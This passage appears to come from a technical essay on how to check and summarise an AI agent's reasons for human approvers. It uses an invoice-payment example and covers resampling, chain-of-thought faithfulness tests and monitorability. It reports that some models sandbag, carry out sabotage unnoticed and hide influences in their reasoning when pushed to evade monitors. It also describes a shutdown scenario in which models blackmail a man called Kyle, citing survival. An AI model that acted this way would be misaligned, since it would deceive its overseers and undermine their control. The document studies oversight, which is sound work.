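The point of commitment can move when an engineer adds reruns. Suppose the agent would change its decision in 5% of reruns from step 6. With twenty reruns, the engineer has a 36% chance of seeing no change, but with a thousand they would almost certainly see one. Under the rule, the point of commitment would then be step 6, even though step 3 affected the decision far more. An engineer can avoid this by deciding in advance how large an effect has to be to count, or by reporting the change at every step.

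Resampling also misses mistakes that the agent makes every time. If the agent always accepted new bank details, all 120 reruns would end in a payment proposal and there would be no point of commitment, even though the unconfirmed account would still be the reason to refuse. To find that reason, the engineer would have to set the action or replace the bank details.

Who&When and Shah can also select different steps in the same run. Who&When picks the earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the run, and Shah picks the last step at which a different choice was still likely to help. If the agent searched the wrong mailbox at step 2 and missed a warning from the supplier, an expert might label step 2 as the decisive error. Resampling would still select step 3, because the agent could have asked for confirmation without seeing the warning. A developer who wants to fix the search needs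 to know about step 2, but step 3 is more useful to an approver, who can still ask for the confirmation that the agent skipped.

### When two steps matter together

Shah estimates Shapley values to divide an effect between steps that interact. In his test case, the outcome is bad only if two particular steps both go wrong. A third step has no influence.

The exact total effect in this case is 1 − q² = 0.91, where q = 0.3 is the chance that a given step goes wrong when the agent chooses again.

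- If both steps are redrawn, the outcome is bad 9% of the time.
- If one step keeps its original bad action, the figure is 30%.
- If both do, it is 100%.

Fixing the first step before the second therefore adds 21 points, and fixing it after the second adds 70. The first step's score is the average, 45.5 points or 0.455, and the second step gets the same score. Shah's estimates were 0.44 for the first step, 0.45 for the second and about 0 for the third, with a total of 0.909. Testing one step at a time would give the first step 0.91, since redrawing it also redraws the second, and the second step 0.70. Those two scores count part of the effect twice.

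Shapley values take a lot of computation because the number of combinations doubles with every added step. Six steps have 64 combinations and 30 have more than a billion, so Shah samples random orders of the steps and stops at a fixed limit.

He ran both validation tests on small simulated processes in which he had planted the cause. In a three-step case, the method correctly identified the middle step as pivotal. These tests show that the calculations recover a known answer, but they do not measure how often the method finds the right step in a real agent's run.

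### What 20 reruns can establish

The intervals in the payment example are Wilson intervals, a standard way of expressing the uncertainty of a proportion. If a share p̂ of n reruns ends in a payment proposal, the 95% interval is

[ p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

When all reruns have the same result, the lower end simplifies to n/(n + z²). For 20 out of 20, this is 20/23.84, or 84%. The engineer can say that the agent nearly always pays after step 3, but she can't rule out that it would hold one time in ten. To raise the lower end to 95%, she would need 73 payments in 73 reruns, and to raise it to 99%, 381 in 381.

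Twenty reruns are enough to find step 3 because its effect is so large, but they could not distinguish a step that has no effect from one that raises the chance of payment from 40% to 50%.

The cost grows quickly with the length of the run. A rerun from the first of n steps repeats all n, a rerun from the second repeats n − 1, and so on. With R reruns from each step, the total is

R × n(n + 1)/2

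assuming that reruns are as long as the original. The six-step payment run takes 420 agent steps. A run with 30 steps takes 20 × 465 = 9,300, which is 310 times the work of the original.

An engineer can avoid most of this work by using binary search to find the step where the agent committed to the outcome. She tests a step in the middle, then moves later if having the agent choose again there still changes the outcome, and earlier if it doesn't. For 30 steps, she needs at most five tests, which take no more than 3,000 agent steps in total. This works only if the agent never reopens the decision after committing. Otherwise, the search may miss the step that settled the outcome.

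### Tools with real effects

If the payment tool were live, 20 reruns that all ended in payment would send €960,000. Shah leaves real tools with side effects out of scope and uses simulated ones in his demonstrations. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that an agent cannot go back and try again after sending an email or deleting a file.

The payment question is easier than most because its outcome is what the agent proposes. Software can stop each rerun when the agent asks to pay or decides to hold, before any money moves. It also has to block other actions during the rerun, such as emails to the supplier. If the agent repeats a lookup exactly as it made it in the original run, the software can return the saved result.

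A rerun becomes difficult when the agent takes a new path, such as asking the supplier to confirm the account, because no saved answer exists. The engineer can count the request as a hold and end the rerun, or she can invent an answer and let the agent continue. If she invents a confirmation, the agent will probably pay, and the same choice at step 3 will count as a payment. She therefore has to decide before the reruns which actions count as holding.

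External systems may also have changed since the original run. Liu and Li warn that the text of a run is often not enough to restore its state, because services change and some information is never logged. In a rerun tomorrow, the agent might choose to hold only because the discount has expired.

### Models that do not repeat themselves

Shah explains that hosted models can give different answers to identical text even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness, because small rounding differences depend on which other requests the provider is processing at the same time. Some recent models do not let developers choose a temperature at all. He therefore wants engineers to report how often a replay reproduces the original actions. A company that runs its own model can repeat a run exactly if it processes one request at a time and fixes the random seed.

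The software around the model can also behave differently when a run is restored. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then continued each one with a fixed program instead of a model. Restored copies of the same state always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states left out the current position in the random number sequence. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original.

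An engineer should therefore compare restored runs with the original, since the restored runs can agree with one another and all be wrong. In this experiment, the final scores never changed, so she would not have noticed the problem from the scores alone. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether such differences affect how a model-driven agent behaves.

If the run can't be repeated exactly, she can still support a claim such as "the agent usually holds when it chooses again at step 3", but she can't establish what would have happened in this run.

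### Can an approver wait for this?

If each agent step takes three seconds, the 9,300 steps in the longer example take almost eight hours when the reruns happen one after another. Running all the reruns at once takes about 90 seconds, the length of the longest one. Reruns of the six-step payment run would take 21 minutes in sequence or 18 seconds in parallel. Parallel reruns can therefore make the wait a minor obstacle, but the company still has to pay for every rerun, provide safe copies of its tools, and have saved the agent's state at each step as well as at the approval request.

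The reruns may well be worth it for a payment of €48,000 to a changed account, but they make little sense for each of the dozens of prompts in a coding task. A company could also start them while the agent is still working, or test only the steps where a rule flags something unusual, such as new bank details.

Rerunning only the last step would take little compute, but it could reassure an approver for the wrong reason. In the example, the agent looks very confident because it proposes payment in all 20 reruns from step 6, but those reruns all start after it has accepted the new account. When rerun from step 3, it proposes payment in only 8 out of 20, which would give an approver good reason to phone the supplier.

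### Before the act, without a known failure

Who&When, like most of the methods tested on it, starts from a run known to have failed. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes the aim as finding out whether an agent failed, why, and when the failure became inevitable. An approver has to decide before anyone knows whether the payment is a mistake, so there may be no "earliest error whose correction would have saved the run" to find.

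Resampling still works if the engineer changes the outcome it measures from success or failure to what the agent proposes. A run scores 1 if the agent proposes payment and 0 if it holds. The point of commitment is then the step that settled the choice to pay rather than hold. That step need not be an error. If the supplier really has changed banks, accepting the new account at step 3 was decisive and happened to be right.

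A method that looks for errors has the harder task of first determining whether there is one. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 693 runs, 250 of which did not contain the kind of error being studied, a plausible but false result. GPT-5 correctly judged whether a run contained one in 70.6% of cases, where guessing would give about 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model at finding the responsible step in the faulty runs, and it was right 41.1% of the time. For errors in tool use, which are the most relevant to payments, five commercial models found the step 11.6% of the time on average. The runs were harder than usual because the researchers had removed those on which four models fully agreed, and newer models would probably do better.

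A fairly accurate judge will still raise many false alarms if bad payments are rare. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 proposed payments are bad, and a judge correctly classifies 70% of the good ones and 70% of the bad ones. It would flag 7 bad payments and 297 good ones. Only about 1 warning in 43 would be justified, and approvers would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

Oh and colleagues score each step without reruns or a known failure. They compare a model that has been through reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful behaviour, with an earlier version of the same model. The score for an action a in a state s is

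β log [ π(a | s) / π₀(a | s) ]

where π and π₀ are the probabilities that the trained and earlier models give to the action, and β is a positive constant from the training. Under ideal training, this equals the action's advantage, meaning how much better the expected result is than the trained model's average from the same state. The subtraction in the payment example measures something similar, but for the chance of payment. On Who&When, the score came close to the accuracy of a method trained specifically to find the faulty step.

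The calculation is quick enough to finish while an approver waits, but it needs the probabilities from both versions of the model, so Oh and colleagues could use only openly released models. It also measures progress towards whatever the training rewarded. If the training rewarded finishing tasks quickly, accepting new bank details without a phone call could score well.

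## Checking the reason the agent gives

Reruns take time and money, but the accounts agent can add "because the invoice matches the order" to its approval request in a moment, at almost no cost. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, which researchers call a chain of thought, and developers can show the approver at least a summary of it. Both the stated reason and the chain of thought may be faithful to how the agent decided, or may only sound plausible.

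### Planting an influence

The classic test of faithfulness adds something to the model's input that ought not to matter.

1. Ask the model the same question many times, with and without a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)".
2. Confirm that the model answers B more often when it sees the hint.
3. Read the reasoning in the runs that ended in B, and count how often it mentions the hint.

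Turpin and colleagues made this test well known in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). Chen and colleagues later gave hints to models trained to reason at length, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). In both studies, models changed their answers because of a hint and often did not mention the hint.

Counting mentions alone doesn't give the agent's honesty rate, because the agent would have made some of the same decisions anyway. Suppose an engineer adds a colleague's note, "This supplier is always fine", to what the accounts agent reads. The agent proposes payment in 30 of 100 runs without the note and in 80 of 100 with it. In 40 of those 80 runs, it cites the note as an influence in its reasoning. Dividing 40 by 80 gives 50%, but the 80 includes payments the agent would have proposed without the note.

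Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, work out what such counts can establish. Let p₁ and p₀ be the rates of payment with and without the note, and let m be the share of payments with the note whose reasoning credits it. At least a fraction

R = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁

of the payments made with the note happened because of it. The share r of these payments whose reasoning credits the note then lies between two limits:

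max{0, (m + R − 1)/R} ≤ r ≤ min{1, m/R}

Here R is 50/80, or 0.625, and m is 0.5, so r is between 20% and 80%. If all 40 mentions came from the 50 payments that the note caused, the agent disclosed the note's influence in 80% of those payments. If 30 of the mentions came from payments that would have happened anyway, the agent disclosed it in only 10 of the 50, or 20%.

The upper limit is a widely used "monitorability score", so a published score can make a model look more open than it is. When Fu and colleagues trained one small model to disclose influences, a score based on the upper limit rose 12 points on one task, while the same score based on the lower limit fell 6. The two limits are equal when p₀ is zero, so an engineer can get a clear answer by planting the note in cases where the agent would otherwise always hold.

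A model's failure to mention a hint is also weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it seems. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) reports that models mentioned hints far more often when given more room to write, up to 90% of the time in some settings.

### What developers reported in late 2026

Simple hints also no longer mislead the best models. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out that tests that rely on models falling for hints have less to measure as models improve. They quote Anthropic's statement in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 documentation that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

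Hints cover only one way that reasoning can mislead. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists three, each with its own test.

| How the reasoning misleads | Test |
|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer first and then writes a justification | Plant an influence and see whether the reasoning mentions it |
| The model needs the extra text in order to compute, but the words do not describe the computation | Alter or delete parts of the text and see whether performance falls |
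| The model hides information in its choice of words | Paraphrase the text and see whether performance falls |

They found no leading developer that publishes results for all three.

Developers report on monitorability, which is how reliably someone who reads the reasoning can detect a particular behaviour. This is a lower standard than faithfulness, since reasoning can reveal a plan without fully explaining a decision. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It has more control over what appears in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. In tests that pushed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed.

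OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It saw no evidence of hidden messages in the reasoning, and it found Astra less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. An accounts agent normally has no instruction to hide anything, so these findings do not mean that its stated reasons are false. But seeing nothing suspicious in such a model's reasoning gives an approver less assurance than it would have a year earlier.

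Other developers report smaller changes. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind says Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than the company's earlier models, although its reasoning is still legible, and Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 has slightly more control over its reasoning than an earlier version.

Nobody outside OpenAI has established why Astra's monitorability fell. Press reports suggested a "looped" design, which passes each word through the same layers several times and so allows more computation without written reasoning. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) found no evidence that small open looped models are systematically less monitorable than comparable ordinary ones, but more loops sometimes lowered monitorability. When told to conceal a hint in logic questions, one model scored 77.9% with four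 loops and 41.8% with eight.

### Poker players that ignore their own rule

Planted hints reveal what an agent leaves out of its reasoning. Another check is whether what it does state is consistent. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play Texas Hold'em poker and tested separately whether the agent did what it said it had decided and whether that decision followed from its reasoning.

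Equity is roughly the player's chance of winning the hand. Pot odds are the share of the final pot that the player has to pay to call, or stay in. If the pot holds 50 chips and calling costs 10, the pot odds are 10/60, or 0.167. Calling is worthwhile on average if equity is higher than the pot odds.

Three models each played 200 hands, with four agents at the table. One of the four had to reason step by step and write its decision on a separate, labelled line before acting. Wang compared the written decision with the action, then repeated the comparison using decisions that software guessed from phrases in the reasoning, such as "should raise" or "best to call".

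| Model | Mismatch, decision guessed from phrases | Mismatch, labelled decision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | Too few readable answers | 1.4% |

The agents almost always did what they said they would. The figures of 22% and 26% result from a flaw in the phrase-reading software, which took the last matching phrase as the decision. If an agent wrote "I should raise, although against a stronger player it would be best to call" and then raised, the software would record a decision to call and report a contradiction. It also found no decision in about half of Haiku's answers.

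A low mismatch rate is not very surprising, because the agents wrote the labelled line just before the action, in the same response. The other link was less reliable. In a separate test, Haiku had to write its equity, the pot odds, the rule and its decision on four labelled lines. One answer had these values:

- Equity: 0.42
- Pot odds: 0.167
- Rule: fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it exceeds them by more than 0.05, otherwise call
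- Decision: call

The rule requires a raise because 0.42 is well above the threshold of 0.167 + 0.05 = 0.217. Haiku said a raise was not justified because its hand had only "marginal strength" against several opponents, a factor the rule does not include.

Haiku produced 1,928 complete answers in this test, and 731 of its decisions differed from those of a reference player that used simulated equity. Wang could classify 653 of these errors. Haiku had misjudged its equity in 37.8% of them, and another 28.8% were close calls. In the remaining 218 (33.4%), Haiku stated the numbers and the rule correctly but made a decision that did not follow from them. These 218 decisions make up about 11% of all complete answers, and in all but one, Haiku played more cautiously than the rule required. Poor arithmetic would probably have produced errors in both directions.

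Wang then told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically, without adding caveats, and the share of decisions that broke the rule fell from 13.9% to 6.8%. DeepSeek-Reasoner had the problem in only 3.1% of its complete answers. The size of the gap therefore depends on the model and the prompt. Both models are well behind the best ones of late 2026.

It is also debatable whether the rule was Haiku's own, since the prompt supplied it and told the model to write it out. Haiku's remark about its marginal hand may be closer to its actual reason than the line labelled "rule". Similarly, an accounts agent could correctly quote the company's requirement to confirm changed accounts, note that nobody has confirmed this one, and still propose payment because the supplier "seems reliable". An approver who saw only the quoted policy would assume that the agent had followed it.

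### The sentence that reads like the reason

An agent may write hundreds of sentences of reasoning, and an approver will naturally look for the one that sounds like a motive. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured how much individual sentences matter by resampling within the reasoning.

1. Cut the reasoning just before the sentence of interest, S.
2. Let the model continue from there 100 times.
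3. Keep the continuations that start with a sentence whose meaning differs from that of S.
4. Compare their final answers with those of 100 continuations that keep S.

The importance of the sentence is

D_KL[ p(answers without S) ‖ p(answers with S) ]

where D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if both sets of answers have the same distribution and grows as they diverge.

They applied this to 20 solutions of hard maths problems by a 14-billion-parameter model. Sentences that set out a plan, or that expressed doubt and turned back, mattered more than sentences containing calculations. But when the researchers interrupted the model and forced it to answer at once, the calculations had the largest effect. The results differ because the model needs the calculations to answer, but will nearly always do them once it has chosen a plan, so someone who wants to know what settled the answer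 should look at the plan.

Deleting a sentence may have little effect if the model makes the same point later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resampled again each time the idea returned, until it no longer appeared. They define an idea's resilience as the number of attempts this takes, and they measured the idea's importance only in continuations where it never reappeared.

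They used this method on a well-known fictional scenario in which a model that is about to be shut down can blackmail a man called Kyle over an affair. Four open models each produced 20 traces that ended in blackmail. Some traces included sentences that appear to state a motive, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". These sentences were the easiest to get rid of, and removing them hardly changed what the models did. Their importance was between 0.001 and 0.003, which for a choice between two outcomes is a shift of at most about four percentage points. Sentences that planned the threat, such as one about emailing Kyle, had a larger effect.

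The sentence that seems to explain the decision may therefore not be the actual reason for it. But the experiment tested the effect of sentences, and a motive can influence a decision without being stated. The threat of shutdown was still in the prompt after the researchers removed every sentence about survival, so it could have shaped the plan directly. Testing the motive itself would require removing the threat from the scenario and seeing whether the models still blackmailed Kyle.

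Macar and colleagues also found that sentences researchers wrote and inserted into a model's reasoning often had little effect. Replacements generated by the model itself had much larger effects, in some cases preventing blackmail completely. So if an engineer inserts "I should confirm the account first" and sees no change, that thought may still affect the agent's decision. These experiments require a model whose full reasoning the engineer can read and edit, which excludes the main hosted services.

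A further experiment showed how a hint can affect a model's answer without being mentioned in its reasoning. The researchers took 40 multiple-choice problems where a professor's wrong suggestion swayed a model, and for each chose one solution that followed the suggestion without mentioning it. They then copied the opening sentences of that solution into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the professor's answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in reasoning with a hint. A note praising the supplier could similarly make the accounts agent slightly less likely to double-check at each step, and no sentence in its reasoning would reveal this.

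### Stated reasons as predictions

Mayne and colleagues defend stated reasons with a different test. A faithful explanation should help a reader better predict what the model would do in a similar case. An approver relies on a stated reason in much the same way.

In their experiment, one model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model then predicts how the first will answer for another real patient who differs in one or two details. It makes this prediction once without the explanation and once with it. The score is

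(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the second model is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the explanations raise its accuracy by 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, so the score is 30%.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the scores ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations from other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a model's own explanations contain some information about its decisions that an outside observer lacks.

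Despite these averages, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car drive on into four men and making it swerve into four women. It chose to let the car drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Anyone who had believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would let the car drive on again.

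Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026), in *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, are more pessimistic about measuring faithfulness. They designed tasks in which the answer reveals which intermediate steps the model must have taken, so they could label reasoning as faithful or unfaithful with some confidence. They then tested existing measures on 3,066 labelled examples from ten models, and most did little better than guessing. The best score for a complete chain of thought was 0.70, which means the measure would rate a faithful example above an unfaithful one 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best score for single steps was 0.59.

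*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tested several measures of faithfulness, including how much a model's answer changes when its reasoning is removed. That measure clearly separated two models but ranked the less faithful one as more faithful.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Mayne and colleagues compare predictions with what models did, so they don't need to know what happened inside the models. Their result is good evidence that stated reasons are informative on average and worth showing to an approver. It doesn't show whether the particular reason she is reading is accurate, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues found no measure that does this well. The predictors in Mayne and colleagues' study were also language models working with short profiles, so a person reading about a long agent run might benefit less.

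### Looking inside the model

Engineers who run an open model can examine its internal activity as well as its text. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with gpt-oss-20b, which had to find a key and unlock a door on a small grid. They stopped its reasoning at many points and measured which move it would make if it had to choose immediately. The preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. The text announced a choice in 753 decisions, and in all but one the preferred move had settled first, typically 523 tokens earlier. Reasons that appear late in a chain of thought may therefore be commentary on a choice the model has already made.

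They also trained small programs, called probes, to read facts from the model's internal activity. Before the model began to reason, the probes could always detect whether it was holding the key. But editing this kind of activity gave the researchers only limited control over the model's next move, so a fact can be present inside a model without determining what it does. Copying in reasoning from another decision redirected the move strongly.

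Attribution graphs, a more ambitious method, trace how features inside a model influence one another as it produces its next token. Bogdan and colleagues consider methods that focus on a single step of computation too fine-grained for models that reason at length. The maths solutions they studied averaged 4,208 tokens, and each token requires its own computation. Their own internal measures, based on which earlier sentences the model attends to, agreed only loosely with resampling (rank correlations of about 0.2).

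None of this yet gives an approver an explanation she can use. Somebody would have to name the internal features, decide which mattered across thousands of tokens and put the result into words. The company would still have to test that explanation by rerunning the agent. Companies that use a hosted model can't inspect its internal activity.

### What an approval request may say

An unchecked reason can appear in the request only as the agent's statement. Each check supports somewhat stronger wording. The figures below are invented.

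| Check | Wording if it passes | Wording if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| None | "The agent says it proposes payment because the invoice matches the order." | |
| Compare the stated facts with the execution log | "The log confirms that the invoice matches the order." | "The agent says the invoice matches the order, but the log does not confirm this." |
| Work out the decision from the agent's stated facts and rule | "Payment follows from the facts and rule the agent stated." | "Under the rule the agent stated, it should hold this invoice." |
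| Ask for the reason ten times | "The agent gave this reason in 9 of 10 answers." | "The agent gave different reasons when asked again." |
| Rerun the decision with the stated reason changed | "The agent proposed payment in 90 of 100 reruns, but in only 15 when the order did not match." | "The agent proposed payment in 90 of 100 reruns, and in 88 when the order did not match." |

Comparing the facts and working out the decision are quick enough to do for every request if the agent writes its facts, rule and decision in labelled fields. The fields are necessary because software that guesses a decision from prose can report contradictions that do not exist, as the poker study shows. The rule should come from the company's policy, because an agent that writes its own rule can choose one that supports its decision.

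For prose that code can't evaluate, a second model can look for faults in the argument. *Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses an auditor to check an agent's reasoning for six faults before the agent acts: missing assumptions, invalid preconditions, unjustified inferences, circular reasoning, contradictions and overgeneralisation. The paper calls reasoning that passes "faithful", meaning that the evidence supports it. But an agent could write a flawless argument for paying the invoice and still have been swayed by something else. The request could include the sentence "A second model found no unsupported step in the agent's argument", which describes only the argument, not the cause of the decision.

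Asking the agent for its reason several times also takes little effort, and it can expose a reason that the agent made up on the spot. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that explanations can vary between runs even when the input is identical, so a single answer should not count as definitive. Matching answers are weaker evidence than conflicting ones, however. Yuan and colleagues warn that repeated samples often share the same hidden assumptions, so an agent may give the same wrong reason every time.

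Only the rerun tests whether the stated reason made a difference. If it passes, the request can omit "the agent says" and include the counts. If it fails, the agent has not necessarily misled anyone, because another factor may have been enough to produce the same decision without the order match. The request should then include a note that the match did not determine the decision by itself.

Before relying on an agent's reasons, the company should test whether planted influences change the agent's decisions without appearing in those reasons. It could add irrelevant notes to copies of old invoices that the agent reliably held, then count how often the agent proposes payment without mentioning the note. The result describes the agent's general habits, so the company should leave it out of requests about individual invoices. The company should repeat the test whenever it changes the model or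 the prompt.

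## Shortening a trace into an explanation

Even a reason that passes every check covers only a small part of the run. An approver may have less than a minute to read, so software has to reduce the trace to a few lines, and the software's designer decides what to leave out.

### Six ways to shorten a run

In the payment run, the agent matched the order (step 1), looked up the supplier and found changed bank details (step 2), accepted them without confirmation (step 3), checked the discount (step 4), filled in the payment form (step 5) and proposed the payment (step 6). A developer could shorten this trace in six ways.

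| Method | What it keeps | What it loses | How to detect the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the trace off | The last few steps, word for word | Everything earlier | Check whether the step that settled the outcome is in the part kept |
| Summarise it | The general course of the run | Details the writer considered minor | Compare each claim with the log, then look for log entries that no claim covers |
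| Name one factor | One fact that made a difference | The other factors, and whether they could have replaced it | Rerun without the factor, then with only that factor |
| Rank several factors | The main factors in order | Which ones the agent needed together | Rerun with several removed at once |
| Give a contrastive reason | What favours the action over one alternative | Whatever favours both equally | Repeat with other alternatives |
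| State the combined consequence | The effect of approving, and the steps that lead to it | The agent's reasons | Open the linked records and look for gaps |

Truncating the trace is crude, but it can't introduce a false statement, because every remaining line is unchanged from the original. If the software keeps only the last three steps, the approver sees the discount, the form and the proposal. With a note that three earlier steps are missing, she would know about the cut, but not that the agent accepted a new bank account in one of those steps.

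A summary is easier to read than a trace, which can make its gaps harder to notice. Vineis and colleagues had a model write summaries directly from traces. Human raters judged 73% of them reasonably complete but rejected nearly half as unfaithful. A second model's general opinion of a summary is not a reliable check either. When people and a model both rated 23 such summaries, people found 22% satisfactory overall and the model found 83% satisfactory.

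The model did better when it had to compare each text with the structured report from the researchers' five-step method. Across 86 texts of all kinds, it caught 14 of the 16 that people considered unfaithful to the trace. It also rejected about 20 of the 70 that people accepted, so a company using this check would need someone to review the rejections.

Contrastive reasons also lose information, though less obviously. Winikoff uses a contrastive question to filter the full explanation, removing the conditions for everything the agent did before the action in question. The rationale is that a person who asks about one action found nothing odd in the earlier ones. That is sensible if she watched the earlier actions, but an approver who first sees the run at step 6 has had no chance to object to step 3.

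Winikoff also has a rule for questions that name no alternative, which reduces the risk of comparing against the wrong one. The software explains the decision against each alternative the agent could have chosen, and keeps any factor that appears in at least one explanation. For the payment, the alternative of holding the invoice adds the order match, paying next week adds the discount, and paying the old account adds the changed bank details. The result is longer, but it includes the fact the approver most needs if the developer thought of the old account as an alternative.

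A combined consequence joins facts from different steps. The screen that Hossain and colleagues designed for the auditor case shows only facts that a complete log also contains, but it connects the raw invoice rows to the attachment and the attachment to the auditor. When the agent writes a new file, the software behind the screen records everything the agent read to write it as a source, whether or not the agent copied anything. This avoids missing a source, but a harmless file of totals would also count as built from raw rows. The approver has to open the record to see what the agent put in the file.

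One sentence may also be too short to explain a decision that depends on a long chain of files. In a study by Hossain and colleagues, participants approved 7 of 30 forbidden actions that depended on several linked steps, and they did no better or worse with a chronological log. The researchers suggest showing these cases as a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation.

### Measuring a short explanation

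Four measures cover most of what can go wrong. We can calculate them using the earlier points rule, which gives 3 points for the match, 2 for the clean history and 2 for the discount. In this example, the agent pays when the total reaches 5 points and gives the changed bank details no weight.

**Sufficiency** means that the named factors are enough to produce the outcome. To test this, an engineer keeps those factors, removes the other candidate factors and counts how often the agent still proposes payment. The match passes the but-for test, but it is not sufficient because it is worth 3 points on its own.

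**Precision and coverage** describe how widely a stated rule holds. They come from Anchors, a method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2018, two years after LIME. An anchor is a rule of the form "if these conditions hold, the model nearly always gives this answer". For payments,

precision = P(agent pays | conditions hold)

coverage = P(conditions hold)

where both probabilities refer to a stated set of cases. Anchors looks for rules whose precision is above a chosen level, and prefers the one with the highest coverage. In this invented example, the set is 100 earlier invoices.

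| Factors present | Points | Invoices | If payment needs 5 | If payment needs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match, history and discount | 7 | 10 | Pays | Pays |
| Match and history | 5 | 50 | Pays | Pays |
| Match and discount | 5 | 5 | Pays | Pays |
| Match only | 3 | 15 | Holds | Holds |
| History and discount | 4 | 4 | Holds | Pays |
| History only, discount only or none | 0–2 | 16 | Holds | Holds |

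The rule "if the invoice matches the order, the agent pays" applies to 80 invoices (80% coverage), and the agent pays 65 of them (81% precision). Adding the clean history as a condition raises precision to 100% but lowers coverage to 60%. Adding the discount as well leaves precision at 100% but lowers coverage to 10%, so a longer list of reasons can be a less useful description of the agent's behaviour than a shorter one.

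These figures stay the same if payment needs only 4 points, but the sentence "Paid because the invoice matched the order" is true at 5 points and misleading at 4. "Because" also implies that the agent holds invoices without a match. At 5 points, it holds all 20 such invoices. At 4 points, it pays the four that have a clean history and a discount. The €48,000 invoice has both, so at 4 points the agent would have paid it even without the match. Engineers should report the result of the but-for test as well as the stated rule's precision and coverage, which don't reveal this difference.

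**Grounding** is the share of factual claims that point to a record supporting them. The record must exist and support the claim. For example, a link to the supplier's file doesn't show that anyone phoned the supplier. A claim about what the agent would have done needs a set of reruns as its record.

**Retained counterevidence** is the share of known facts against the action that appear in the explanation. The agent should not decide which facts count against the action, because an agent that gave the new bank details no weight may not list them. A company can instead write the list in advance. For payments, it might include changed accounts, failed checks and missing confirmations.

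### Four explanations of one payment

Here are four texts that an approver might see, each made from the same trace.

- **Summary:** "The agent checked the order, the supplier and the discount terms, found no problems and prepared the payment."
- **One factor:** "The agent proposes payment because the invoice matches the order (step 1)."
- **Ranked list:** "Reasons for payment: the invoice matches the order (step 1), the supplier has a clean history (step 2) and a discount expires today (step 4)."
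- **Combined consequence:** "Approval would send €48,000 (step 6) to an account that replaced the supplier's old one last week (step 2). The log contains no confirmation of the change."

| Explanation | Named factors sufficient? | Precision, coverage | Claims the log supports | Bank change included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Names none | – | 4 of 5 | No |
| One factor | No | 81%, 80% | 1 of 1 | No |
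| Ranked list | Yes | 100%, 10% | 3 of 3 | No |
| Combined consequence | Names none | – | 3 of 3 | Yes |

The log supports everything in the summary except "found no problems", the claim an approver would be most likely to rely on. The agent saw the changed bank account at step 2 and did not treat it as a problem. Checking each claim against the log would catch this error. But if the summary left out "found no problems", every claim in it would be correct and it would still not mention the changed account.

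The ranked list names enough factors, its rule is always right for the few invoices it covers, and each fact has a record. But the list omits the bank change, as any faithful list of the agent's reasons would, because the agent gave the change no weight. Any explanation that includes only supporting factors has the same gap, however many it lists.

The combined consequence includes the bank change but no reason for the proposal. Adding "Without the order match (step 1), the agent would have held the invoice" provides a reason and keeps the text to three sentences. At 4 points, that addition would be false, and the text would have to mention that any two of the three factors were enough.

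### The argument for a single factor

Someone who wants to show approvers only the decisive factor could argue in four steps.

1. *Approvers have little time, and many skip long explanations.* This is true, but it supports a short explanation, which need not contain only one factor. The three-sentence version above takes a few seconds longer to read than one sentence.
2. *Only information that could change the approver's decision is worth her time.* This is a good rule, and it counts against a single factor as often as it counts in favour. The match with the order fails it, because she would expect a match anyway.
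3. *The agent's decision depended on the decisive factor, so that is the fact to check.* It is one fact to check, because if the match turned out to be false, the agent's case would collapse. But the approver makes her own decision, which can depend on facts the agent ignored. Some decisions also have no single decisive factor.
4. *The approval request should therefore show that factor and nothing else.* This doesn't follow, because the third step confuses what moved the agent with what ought to move the approver.

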